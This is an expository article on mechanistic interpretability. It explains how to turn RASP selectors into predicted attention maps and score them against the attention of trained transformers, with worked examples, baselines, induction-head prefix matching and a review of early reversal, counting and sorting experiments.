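# Comparing learned attention patterns with the selectors of a hypothesized RASP program

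## RASP selectors and attention heads

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind modern language models. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* because transformers had no natural abstract counterpart, whereas recurrent networks, an older architecture, have one in finite automata. A RASP program for a task such as sorting a list or reversing a string specifies how information must move between input positions.

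This makes RASP a convenient language for hypotheses. A researcher who suspects that a trained transformer solves its task in a certain way can write a candidate program, a RASP program proposed as a description of what the network computes. The program's selectors specify which positions each position draws on, and the network's attention maps give the same kind of information as numbers, so the researcher can compare the two directly. How strongly a good match supports the hypothesis depends on what a selector corresponds to inside the network and how much of the candidate program the selector leaves out.

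### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer turns each token in its input (a word, word fragment or single character) into a vector, giving one vector per position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes to it stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

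A layer consists of several attention heads and a feed-forward network. The heads work in parallel and are the only components that move information between positions. The feed-forward network takes the vector at each position separately, passes it through a hidden layer with a non-linear function, and adds the result to the residual stream.

What a single head adds at position $i$ is a weighted sum over positions $j$:

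$$h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at position $j$ as the layer receives it, and $W_{OV}$ is the value-output matrix, the product of the head's value and output weights. The number $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. It comes from an attention score $s_{ij}$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_{im})}$$

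The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights, and $d$ is the width of the head. The right-hand formula is the softmax function, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position $i$, which receives the information, is the query, and each position $j$ that may supply it is a key. The attention map is the table of weights $a_{ij}$, with one row per query and one column per key. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask limits both sums to positions up to and including $i$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) derive the same formulas in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, but they write vectors as rows, so their matrices appear on the other side of the vectors.

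The query-key matrix affects only the weights, and the value-output matrix affects only what the head adds up under those weights.

### The operations of RASP

Every sequence in a RASP program is as long as the input. The built-in sequence `tokens` holds the input itself, and `indices` holds the position numbers starting from zero. For the input "hey", `tokens` is h, e, y and `indices` is 0, 1, 2. Elementwise operations compute each new value from values at the same position, so they can't move information between positions. For the same input, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, and `tokens == "e"` gives false, true, false.

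For that, RASP has a pair of operations. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition $p$ on two values. It returns a selector, a square table of truth values in which

$$S_{ij}=p(k_j,q_i)$$

so that row $i$ marks the positions that position $i$ selects. The condition is pairwise: whether $i$ selects $j$ depends on the query value at $i$ and the key value at $j$, and on nothing else in the sequence. `aggregate` then takes a selector and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the selected columns.

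Weiss and colleagues illustrate the averaging with the input "hey". The selector `select(indices, indices, <)` lets each position select all earlier ones, so position 0 selects nothing, position 1 selects position 0, and position 2 selects positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the values 1, 2, 3 with this selector gives 0, 1, 1.5. The first entry is a default that RASP fills in when a position selects nothing, and the last is the mean of 1 and 2. When a position selects exactly one position, RASP passes the value through without averaging, so a program can move letters as well as numbers.

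### Reversing "hey"

String reversal takes two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The sequence `length` holds the length of the input at every position. It is built into RASP and defined using the operations above. To compute it, every position selects every position and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. For the input "hey", the average is 1/3, and an elementwise operation takes the reciprocal to get 3.

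The queries `length - indices - 1` are therefore 2, 1, 0, while the keys `indices` are 0, 1, 2. An entry of `flip` is true (T) where query and key are equal, and false (F) elsewhere:

| | key 0 (h) | key 1 (e) | key 2 (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0 (h)** | F | F | T |
| **query 1 (e)** | F | T | F |
| **query 2 (y)** | T | F | F |

The second line of the program goes through this table row by row. Row 0 selects position 2 and fetches y, row 1 selects position 1 and fetches e, and row 2 selects position 0 and fetches h, so the output is "yeh". `flip` needs `length` for its queries, and computing `length` takes an attention head of its own, so the program needs two layers with one head in each. Weiss and colleagues tested this prediction on transformers trained to reverse strings.

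In their informal overview, Weiss and colleagues define a selector with $i$ and $j$ exchanged, which transposes the table, although their worked examples all have queries on the rows. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define the entries as above. Someone who confuses the two conventions will look for attention in the wrong direction. The mistake will not show up in reversal, because `flip` is symmetric about its main diagonal, but it will show up with the selector for earlier positions.

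### How the two correspond

The parts of a RASP program line up with the parts of a transformer as follows.

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| sequence of values | contents of the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | feed-forward network |
| selector | attention map |
| aggregate, applied to a selector and values | output of an attention head |

The last two rows follow from the formula for a head. Dividing each row of the selector by the number of positions it selects gives the weights $a_{ij}$. If $W_{OV}x_j$ encodes the value at position $j$, the weighted sum is the average that `aggregate` computes.

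Suitable query and key vectors can produce such weights. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives the standard construction, which represents each value as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the value. For `flip` on "hey", the query at position 0 is 2, which becomes (0, 0, 1). The key at position 2 has the same vector, so its inner product with the query is 1, while the other two keys give 0. In the limit of zero temperature, the softmax puts all the weight on the key that scored 1.

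*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of construction into a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler converts each selector into a query-key matrix and the matching `aggregate` into a value-output matrix, so one line of RASP is implemented in two separate parts of the network.

The correspondence is approximate. Lindner and colleagues qualify every part of it with "roughly", and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) lists the same pairs as "rough functional correspondences". The most obvious difference is in the attention weights. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) points out that `select` and `aggregate` together amount to average-hard attention, in which the highest-scoring keys share the attention equally and all others get zero,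 whereas softmax gives every available key some weight. Lindner and colleagues approximate average-hard attention in their compiled models by multiplying the scores by 100, but a trained model need not have such extreme scores.

A second difficulty is that a selector may select nothing, but the weights in each row of an attention map must sum to one. When a row would otherwise be empty, Tracr puts its attention on a BOS token, a marker at the start of the input. Causal masks also cause problems, because RASP by default lets positions draw on later ones. `flip` depends on this, since position 0 has to fetch its letter from the end of the string. Under a causal mask, `flip` would fail, and so would the standard way of computing `length`.

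The match between elementwise operations and feed-forward networks is also loose in that RASP places almost no restriction on elementwise operations. Weiss and colleagues justify this by the known result that a feed-forward network with enough hidden units can approximate practically any function. The elementwise lines of a candidate program therefore rule out little on their own. The program's selectors are far more specific, which is a good reason to check them first.

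Later work has narrowed some of these gaps by changing the language. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect in which a selector holds real-valued scores and `aggregate` applies softmax to them. They prove that any transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact translation into this dialect, provided that its layer normalization (a rescaling step before each part of a layer) behaves linearly. However, a selector in the raw translation is a matrix of learned numbers, which becomes a readable rule such as "key equals query" only if a later simplification step succeeds.

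### Three claims in one line

Suppose a researcher proposes `reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)` as a description of one head in a trained model. The first claim is about positions. In an input of length $n$, position $i$ is supposed to attend to position $n-1-i$. The second claim is about values, that the head retrieves the identity of the token at that position. The third is about use, that the model outputs what the head retrieves, because this is the program's last line.

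Each claim can be true while another is false. If `indices` replaces `tokens` in the line, the selector stays the same, but the output on "hey" becomes 2, 1, 0 instead of "yeh". Similarly, a trained head's attention pattern does not determine its output. The residual stream at the last position of "hey" can hold the letter y, the position number 2 and anything else earlier layers have written there, and the value-output matrix determines which of these the head passes on. Elhage and colleagues write that the choice of source positions is "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it to the destination.

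The translation by Huang and colleagues shows the separation in program form. For every head in the first layer, it contains two `aggregate` lines with identical attention weights, one collecting tokens and the other collecting positions. Because the weights are identical, we cannot tell from the attention map which line matters to the model's behaviour.

The claim about use concerns what happens to the information a head writes into the residual stream. It may feed a later feed-forward network, the model's final output or a later head. In the last case, Elhage and colleagues distinguish whether the information enters the later head's queries, keys or values. In the reversal program, the head that computes `length` matters only because its result enters the queries of `flip`.

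Huang and colleagues extracted a program from a transformer trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. This program depends on the keys instead. Its first head attends from each position to the one before and collects the token there. A later selector uses these tokens as keys to find the position whose preceding token equals the current one. The second head then fetches the token at that position, which is the next one to write. If the first head's output went straight to the model's prediction, the same attention map would belong to a program that repeats the previous token.

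Information can be present in the residual stream without anything later depending on it. Huang and colleagues translated a model with four layers of four heads each, trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The literal translation had 16,201,616 lines because it listed every path through which information could flow. Three lines remained after they removed everything that had no appreciable effect on the model's answers.

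Comparing an attention map with a selector tests only the claim about positions, because the comparison uses the weights $a_{ij}$ and not the value-output matrix or any later layer. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, distinguishes "where" a head reads, which anyone can see by plotting its attention map, from "what" it moves, which is a dense vector with no coordinates that a person could readily name. For example, setting a head's value-output matrix to zero removes the head's contribution to the model but leaves its attention map on the same input unchanged.

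## Turning a selector into a predicted attention map and scoring the match

A trained model's attention map is a table of numbers, but a candidate program's selector contains only truth values. To compare the two on the same input, a researcher has to convert the selector into a predicted map, the attention map that the selector implies, and then choose a way to measure how far the two maps differ.

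### From truth values to weights

The researcher evaluates the selector on the input, sets to false every entry that a causal mask would forbid, and divides each row by the number of positions still selected. Let $S_{ij}$ be the selector, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 where position $i$ may attend to position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The predicted weight is then

$$P_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_m S_{im}M_{im}}$$

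The causal mask has to be applied before each row of the selector is divided by its sum. For example, on the input "aab", the selector `same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)` makes each position select every copy of its own token. Position 0 selects positions 0 and 1, but the mask removes position 1, so the predicted weight on position 0 is 1. Dividing before masking would leave a weight of 1/2 on position 0, and the row would not sum to one, as the output of a softmax must.

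Lindner and colleagues mask each selector when they evaluate RASP programs causally, and they note that programs generally need adapting as a result. For example, a program that counts the copies of each letter returns 2, 2, 1 on "aab" without a mask and 1, 2, 1 with one. So before comparing maps, it is worth checking that the masked program still solves the task.

### Rows that select nothing

Weiss and colleagues use the following selector to find out whether a token has occurred before:

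```
prev_copy = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
```

On the input "§aab", where § is the BOS token, position 2 selects position 1 and the other three positions select nothing. The formula above divides by zero for those three rows, so the prediction needs a default position to receive each row's attention weight.

Attention heads in Tracr's compiled models use BOS as a fallback. The compiler scores selected keys 1 and other keys 0, adds 1/2 to the score of BOS, and multiplies every score by 100. If a row selects an ordinary token, that token scores 50 points higher than BOS, which leaves BOS with a share of about $e^{-50}$. If the row selects nothing, BOS scores 50 points higher than every other key and gets practically all the weight.

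Trained models sometimes learn a similar default. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, certain heads attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, or to the first token if the current one has not appeared before. Other models may default to a different token, such as a separator. The default is therefore part of the hypothesis, and the researcher should fix it before looking at the learned maps. Huang and colleagues write it into the program, with one rule for ordinary tokens and another for special ones.

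If BOS is the default, `prev_copy` predicts this map for "§aab":

| | key 0 (§) | key 1 (a) | key 2 (a) | key 3 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0 (§)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 1 (a)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 2 (a)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 3 (b)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Counting requires an extra position

The right predicted map sometimes differs from the selector as written, even in rows that are not empty. The main example is `selector_width`, the RASP operation that counts how many positions each position selects. An average cannot produce this count directly, because if every selected position supplies a 1, dividing their sum by the number of selected positions always gives 1.

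Weiss and colleagues solve this by making every position select position 0 as well, and by letting only position 0 supply a 1:

```
or0    = same_tok or select(indices, 0, ==)
light0 = indicator(indices == 0)
width  = 1 / aggregate(or0, light0) - 1
```

On "§aab", without a causal mask, the head that implements this has the following map:

| | key 0 (§) | key 1 (a) | key 2 (a) | key 3 (b) | count |
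|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0 (§)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 1 (a)** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| **query 2 (a)** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| **query 3 (b)** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the rows for "a", the head attends equally to three positions. Only § supplies a 1, so the head outputs 1/3, and the feed-forward network turns this into 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. In general, a position that selects $w$ ordinary tokens gives § a weight of $1/(1+w)$. Tracr builds the same map by adding 1 to the score of BOS instead of 1/2, so that BOS always ties with the selected keys. (Without a BOS token, the program needs a second selector to correct the count.)

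The prediction should come from the selector that the compiled program uses. A prediction derived from `same_tok` alone would put 1/2 on each "a" and nothing on § in the rows for "a", so a head that counted perfectly would appear to misplace a third of its attention.

Selectors joined by "or" cause a different problem. Suppose a program selects positions that hold the same token or come immediately before. For the second "a" in "aab", position 0 satisfies both conditions and position 1 only the first, so the predicted map gives each of them 1/2. A head that adds the scores for each condition gives position 0 a score of 2 and position 1 a score of 1. Once these scores are multiplied by 100, position 0 receives all the weight. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside very restricted cases, no single query-key matrix can implement "or" for two selectors whose inputs occupy separate parts of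 the residual stream. An earlier layer can avoid this limit by combining the inputs into one variable. `selector_width` avoids the problem because no ordinary token equals §.

### Scoring a single row

Suppose that a selector picks positions 1 and 3 out of five, so that the predicted row is $p=(0,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, and that the trained head's row is $a=(0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0.05,\ 0.2,\ 0.05)$. Common scores give the following results:

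| Score | Definition for one row | Value |
|---|---|---|
| selected weight | sum of $a_j$ over the selected keys | 0.8 |
| top-key agreement | whether the key with the largest $a_j$ is a selected one | yes |
| squared distance | $\sum_j (p_j-a_j)^2$ | 0.115 |
| mean squared error | squared distance divided by the number of keys | 0.023 |
| intersection over union | $\sum_j\min(p_j,a_j)\,/\,\sum_j\max(p_j,a_j)$ | 0.54 |
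| Jensen-Shannon divergence | average divergence of $p$ and $a$ from their midpoint | 0.105 nats |

**Selected weight** is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of the head's attention that goes where the program predicts. It is the default in the *head_detector* module of TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of transformers. The score does not depend on how the head divides its attention among the selected keys, so a row with 0.4 on each of positions 1 and 3 would also score 0.8. A more serious weakness is that it favours broad selectors, since one that selects every position scores 1 for any head.

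**Top-key agreement**, averaged over rows, is the fraction of queries whose most-attended key is a selected one. It is useful when the selector picks one key per row. In the example it depends only on position 1, and it would not change if position 3 received no attention. It also ignores the margin, so a head that gives the right key slightly more attention than any other scores the same as one that attends only to that key.

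**Squared distance**, summed over all rows, is the squared Frobenius distance between the two maps. Dividing by the number of entries gives the **mean squared error**, which Weiss and colleagues used to train transformers towards the attention maps of a RASP program, multiplying it by 100 because it was so small. A small mean squared error can be misleading when inputs are long. If a head puts all its weight on one wrong key out of 100, the squared distance for that row is 2, but the mean squared error is 0.02, lower than in the example. Both measures can also be misleadingly small when attention is diffuse. Two rows that each spread their weight evenly over 50 keys, with no key in common, have a squared distance of only 0.04.

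**Intersection over union** is 0 for those two rows. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used it to rank programs that a language model had written to reproduce attention maps. In the example, the minima add up to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the maxima to 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54. Because both rows sum to one, the score depends only on the total misplaced weight. If $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.3, the score is $(1-d)/(1+d)$. It therefore cannot distinguish attention that leaks to unselected keys from attention divided unevenly among selected keys. The row (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) has no leakage and the row (0.15, 0.35, 0.15, 0.35, 0) has an even division, but both score 0.54. Reporting selected weight as well would distinguish them.

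The **Jensen-Shannon divergence** comes from information theory:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,a)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\ln\frac{a_j}{m_j},\qquad m_j=\frac{p_j+a_j}{2}$$

Terms with a weight of zero count as zero. The two sums are 0.131 and 0.079, and half their total is 0.105. The score uses the midpoint $m$ because the simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence of $a$ from $p$ is infinite if the head gives any weight to an unselected key, and softmax always does. The score runs from 0 for identical rows to $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ for rows with no overlap. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) used the average score to compare a model's attention with that of a simplified copy. The score is harder to interpret than a share of attention, and it can be surprisingly lenient, as the comparison with baselines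 below shows.

None of these scores accounts for the value vectors at the positions a head attends to. A head may attend to BOS when the value vector there is so short that it adds almost nothing to the head's output. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that key, then rescaling the row to sum to one. If position 0 in the example were BOS, with a value vector a tenth as long as the others, the selected weight would rise from 0.8 to 0.88. The corrected score no longer depends only on where the head attends, since two heads with identical attention maps can get different results, so it is best to report it next to the raw score.

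### Baselines

A score means little without the score of a worthless prediction to compare it with. In the next table, the learned row from the example stays fixed and the predicted keys vary.

| Predicted keys | Selected weight | Intersection over union | Squared distance | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| 1 only | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.215 | 0.164 |
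| all five, equally | 1 | 0.43 | 0.215 | 0.109 |
| 0 only | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.215 | 0.526 |
| one at random (average) | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.015 | 0.46 |

The uniform prediction, which contains no hypothesis about the head, has the highest selected weight. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence is within 0.004 of that of the selector for positions 1 and 3. Intersection over union and squared distance separate the two more clearly. So this row provides modest evidence for the selector, even though a selected weight of 0.8 seems high.

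A first-token baseline matters most for selectors with many empty rows. In the map that `prev_copy` predicts for "§aab", three of the four rows put all their weight on BOS. A head that always attends to the first token would match those three rows without comparing any tokens, for a selected weight of 0.75 and an intersection over union of 3/5. Such heads are common enough to distort a ranking. Hayes and colleagues inferred that the heads their programs matched best were mostly these "attention sinks". One remedy is to score empty and non-empty rows separately. TransformerLens also has options to exclude attention to BOS, or to the current token, from the comparison.

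Hayes and colleagues used two random baselines, one that picks a new key for every row and one that picks a single column for the whole map. The second is harder to beat if a head attends mostly to one position. An untrained copy of the model is another useful baseline because it has the same mask and architecture as the trained one.

### Inputs that separate rival selectors

If two selectors predict the same attention map on an input, a perfect score on that input does not favour either one. On "§aa", `prev_copy` makes the second "a" attend to the first, and the other two rows fall back on BOS. The selector for the previous position, `select(indices, indices - 1, ==)`, predicts the same map.

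On "§aba" the predictions diverge:

| | earlier copy of the same token | previous position |
|---|---|---|
| **query 0 (§)** | § by default | § by default |
| **query 1 (a)** | § by default | § |
| **query 2 (b)** | § by default | first a |
| **query 3 (a)** | first a | b |

Only the last two rows provide evidence about which selector is right. A researcher can find such rows before running the model by computing the intersection over union of the two predicted maps, which is 1 on "§aa" and 1/3 on "§aba". The researcher can then leave out inputs on which the maps agree almost everywhere, or at least keep them from dominating the average.

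In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) designed inputs of this sort for a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In ordinary text, the head's attention linked names of places and people, which suggested that it connected related names. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in a certain country, although one was foreign. If the head connected related names, it should have attended from the country to that country's own cities. Instead, it attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others in 98% of the sentences.

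### The prefix-matching score

The best-known selector test predates most work on comparing trained models with RASP programs. It identifies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. When such a head reaches the second "b" in "abcab", it attends to "c", the token that followed the first "b", and makes the model more likely to write "c" next. The rule about where to attend is the one in the string-copying program described earlier, and it takes two lines of RASP:

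```
prev_token = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
induction  = select(prev_token, tokens, ==)
```

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used a prefix-matching score to measure how well heads follow this rule. They repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times after a start token, and averaged the attention from each token to the tokens that had followed its earlier copies. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) gives pseudo-code for a version of this procedure that computes the selected weight of `induction`. For each token after the first copy of the sequence, it adds up the attention to all the positions that the rule selects, then averages over tokens.

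In ordinary text, a head might appear to follow the rule only because it attends to words that often come next in English. Random token sequences rule out that explanation, as Olsson and colleagues point out. Without a start token, some heads that match prefixes in real text get anomalously low scores.

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, so that the rule selects a single key for each query in the second copy. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. They put chance at 1/128, or about 0.008, and found that an untrained model scored about 0.006. Nearly uniform attention under a causal mask should give a score close to the lower figure, because queries in the second copy can attend to between 129 and 256 positions, and an even spread over them puts an average of about 0.005 on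 the selected key. The 0.3 threshold is far above this baseline. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in the language model Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3, and that some reach 0.98.

The rule is easy to misstate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after it. Olsson and colleagues corrected their definition after publication because it referred in two places to tokens that "were preceded by" the current token instead of tokens that "were followed by" it. On "abcab", the two rules say the last "b" should attend to different positions, so a head that follows one rule perfectly scores 0 on the other. Writing out the selector and evaluating it on a short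 string is a quick way to catch such errors.

Testing on repeated random sequences doesn't rule out every alternative to the induction rule. When a sequence of 128 tokens occurs twice, the induction rule always selects the token exactly 127 positions back, so a head that attended 127 positions back regardless of the tokens would also get a perfect score. Such a head is implausible in a large language model but not in a small one trained on inputs of fixed length. Varying the length of the repeated sequence rules it out, and the pseudo-code in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* does this by tying the length to the random seed.

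Another rival is an induction head that uses more than one preceding token. Saanum (2025) tested for this using inputs where the same token appears in different contexts with different successors. The plain rule selects every past successor, whereas the context-sensitive rule selects only those from matching contexts. Most of the induction heads attended more to matching contexts. One of them attended evenly across contexts for the first three repetitions before shifting towards the matching ones, so its score against either rule depends on the input's length.

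The score can also be too low on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words sound alike. This is induction on sounds, which a score that compares tokens does not count.

### The best of many candidates

The more selectors a researcher tries, the better the best of them will look. Suppose a head puts all its attention on one of ten keys in each of three test rows, and 1,000 worthless selectors each pick a key at random in every row. Each selector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three rows, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$. With ten test rows, that chance falls to about one in ten million. Real candidates are not independent guesses. Neighbouring rows of an attention map also often resemble each other, so the number of rows overstates the evidence. Searching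 a thousand heads for the best fit to one selector inflates the result in the same way.

Choosing the best of many programs can raise the score substantially. Hayes and colleagues compared the program written for each head with the best one from all those written for the same model. In GPT-2, a different program scored best for 95.8% of heads, and the average intersection over union rose by 0.15. In TinyLlama, which has more heads and therefore more programs to choose from, it rose by 0.39. Part of the gain is probably genuine, since a program written for one head may describe another better. Measuring how much is genuine requires choosing the program on some inputs and scoring it on others. Baselines need the same treatment, so the best of 1,000 selectors should be compared with the best of 1,000 random ones.

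Testing on new inputs of the same kind exposes lucky matches, but not rules that hold only for that kind of input. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second part of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The examples suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the strong attention stopped after 1986. Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in small transformers trained on nested brackets. They reduced the second layer's keys and queries to a few dimensions and compared the simplified model with the original. On bracket structures that had occurred in training, four dimensions were enough for the two models to make almost identical predictions. On new structures, which the original model handled almost perfectly, the models' attention maps and predictions diverged.

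## The first comparisons: reversing, counting and sorting

Weiss and colleagues made the first comparisons of this kind in 2021, in the paper that introduced RASP. They plotted the attention patterns of trained transformers as heatmaps beside the selectors of their own programs and judged by eye whether the two looked alike, without scoring the match.

### Eight tasks, four models each

The comparison covered eight tasks. Reversal uses the two-line program from the first section. Counting, which the paper calls the histogram task, computes how often each position's token occurs in the input, and has one version with a BOS token and one without. Double counting computes, for each position, how many distinct tokens occur as often as the token there. On "§abbc" the answers for the four letters are 2, 1, 1, 2, because "a" and "c" both occur once and only "b" occurs twice. Sorting puts the tokens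 in alphabetical order, "most frequent" lists the distinct tokens from most to least common, and the last two tasks check whether brackets balance.

A RASP program implies a model size because each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than anything its selector or values depend on. For each task, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the size their program implied, varying the learning rate and how quickly it decayed. The training set had 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, and the test set had 1,000 more of the same kind. Reversal and sorting used an alphabet of 100 tokens, while the counting tasks and "most frequent" used an alphabet of 26. The training objective did not include the selectors.

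| Task | Layers | Heads per layer (maximum) | Best accuracy | Do the maps match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reversal | 2 | 1 | 99.99% | partly |
| counting, with BOS | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| counting, without BOS | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | no |
| double counting | 2 | 2 | 99.58% | no |
| sorting | 2 | 1 | 99.96% | no |
| most frequent | 3 | 2 | 95.99% | no |
| brackets, one type | 2 | 1 | 99.67% | no |
| brackets, two types | 3 | 1 | 99.85% | no |

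The accuracies show that the predicted sizes are large enough for almost every task. The last column suggests that it is hard to infer a model's mechanism from its behaviour. All eight programs solve their tasks, and seven of the eight models nearly always gave the same answers as their programs, but only one model had the attention maps that its program predicts.

The judgements in that column also rest on limited evidence. tech-srl's *rasp-exps* (2021), the code for these experiments, draws one model's heatmaps for one input at a time, and the published comparisons show only one input per task. How much one input can reveal depends on the task.

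### Reversal

For the input "abcde", the program predicts two attention maps. In the first layer, every position attends to all five positions with a weight of 1/5 each, to compute `length`. In the second layer, `flip` makes position 0 attend to position 4, position 1 to position 3, and so on.

The trained model's second-layer head had the pattern of `flip`. A fixed rule under which position $i$ attends to position $4-i$ would produce the same pattern on a five-letter string. The model's accuracy rules out that rule, because it would fetch the wrong letters from a string of any other length.

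The first-layer head favoured the last position instead of attending uniformly, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the model had found another way to compute the length. In an input of length $n$, the last position is numbered $n-1$, and each query of `flip` is $n-1$ minus the position's own number. A head that fetched the last position's number would therefore give the second layer the value it needs without computing averages and reciprocals. This explanation is a guess, because Weiss and colleagues report only where the head attends.

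No plain RASP selector could have predicted this first-layer map. Whether a position is the last one depends on the length of the input, and a selector's condition uses only one query value and one key value. `select(indices, length - 1, ==)` does pick the last position, but it requires `length`, which is what the head is there to compute. Softmax attention doesn't need the length, because the last position gets most of the weight if attention scores rise steeply with the position number. Weiss and colleagues describe a hypothetical operation, `select_best`, that keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions, and they use it in one of the bracket programs. With position numbers as scores, it would pick the last position here too, so a researcher who considered only ordinary selectors would have missed the right candidate for this head.

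### Counting with a BOS token

The published figure for counting with BOS uses the input "§aabbaabb". In each letter's row, the program predicts a weight of 1/5 on § and on each of the four copies of that letter. The trained head showed this pattern without any training on attention maps, which makes it the clearest success in the paper.

However, the count depends only on the weight on §, and both letters in "§aabbaabb" occur four times, so the predicted weight is 1/5 in every letter's row. A head that always gave § a fifth of its attention would match this prediction just as well. An input such as "§aaabbc" would be more informative, because the predicted weights on § are 1/4 for "a", 1/3 for "b" and 1/2 for "c".

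Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) examined this weight directly in *Counting in Small Transformers*. They trained one-layer, one-head models on sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. In a model with 99.9% accuracy, the weight on BOS differed between tokens that occurred once, three times and five times. When they varied the share of BOS in the input to the feed-forward network, the predicted count changed with it, so the model used BOS to pass on the count, as the RASP program does.

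The rest of the map was closer to the opposite of what `same_tok` predicts, with relatively low attention between copies of the same token and high attention between different tokens. Such a head can still count if all inputs have the same length. Suppose it attends equally to § and to every token that differs from the current one. A token that occurs $w$ times among ten has $10-w$ tokens that differ from it, so § gets a weight of $1/(11-w)$. As $w$ goes from 1 to 3, this weight rises from 1/10 to 1/8, whereas the RASP program predicts a fall from 1/2 to 1/4. The feed-forward network can recover the count from either weight. In the experiments of Weiss and colleagues, the length varied, so a model that counted the tokens that differ would also have needed the length. That may be why their model attended to matching tokens instead.

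### Smaller models

Weiss and colleagues also trained models with fewer heads or layers to test whether the predicted sizes were larger than necessary. The next table gives average test accuracies in percent, with a dash where they did not train a model of that size. In the last column, they doubled both the number of heads and the embedding width, so that each head kept its usual width.

| Task | Predicted size | One head fewer per layer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
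|---|---|---|---|---|
| reversal | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| counting, without BOS | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| double counting | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| sorting | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| most frequent | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| brackets, one type | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| brackets, two types | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

These results test whether the order of steps in the program is necessary, which a heatmap can't show. The program for reversal has to compute the length before it can find the opposite position, and accuracy collapsed when the model had only one layer. So although the program did not match how the first layer attends, it seems to have correctly predicted that the second layer depends on an earlier step. The drop in accuracy doesn't support the particular selector that the program uses for that step, because the two-layer model reversed sequences without it.

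The result for counting without BOS is harder to interpret. Position 0 holds an ordinary token, so the program needs one head to count the matches at all other positions and a second to check whether position 0 matches. On "aab", the first head's output gives a count of 1 for every letter, and the second adds 1 for each "a" and nothing for "b", so the final counts are 2, 2, 1. With only one head, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 91.9%. The second head evidently helps, but a model with no way to count would have done far worse.

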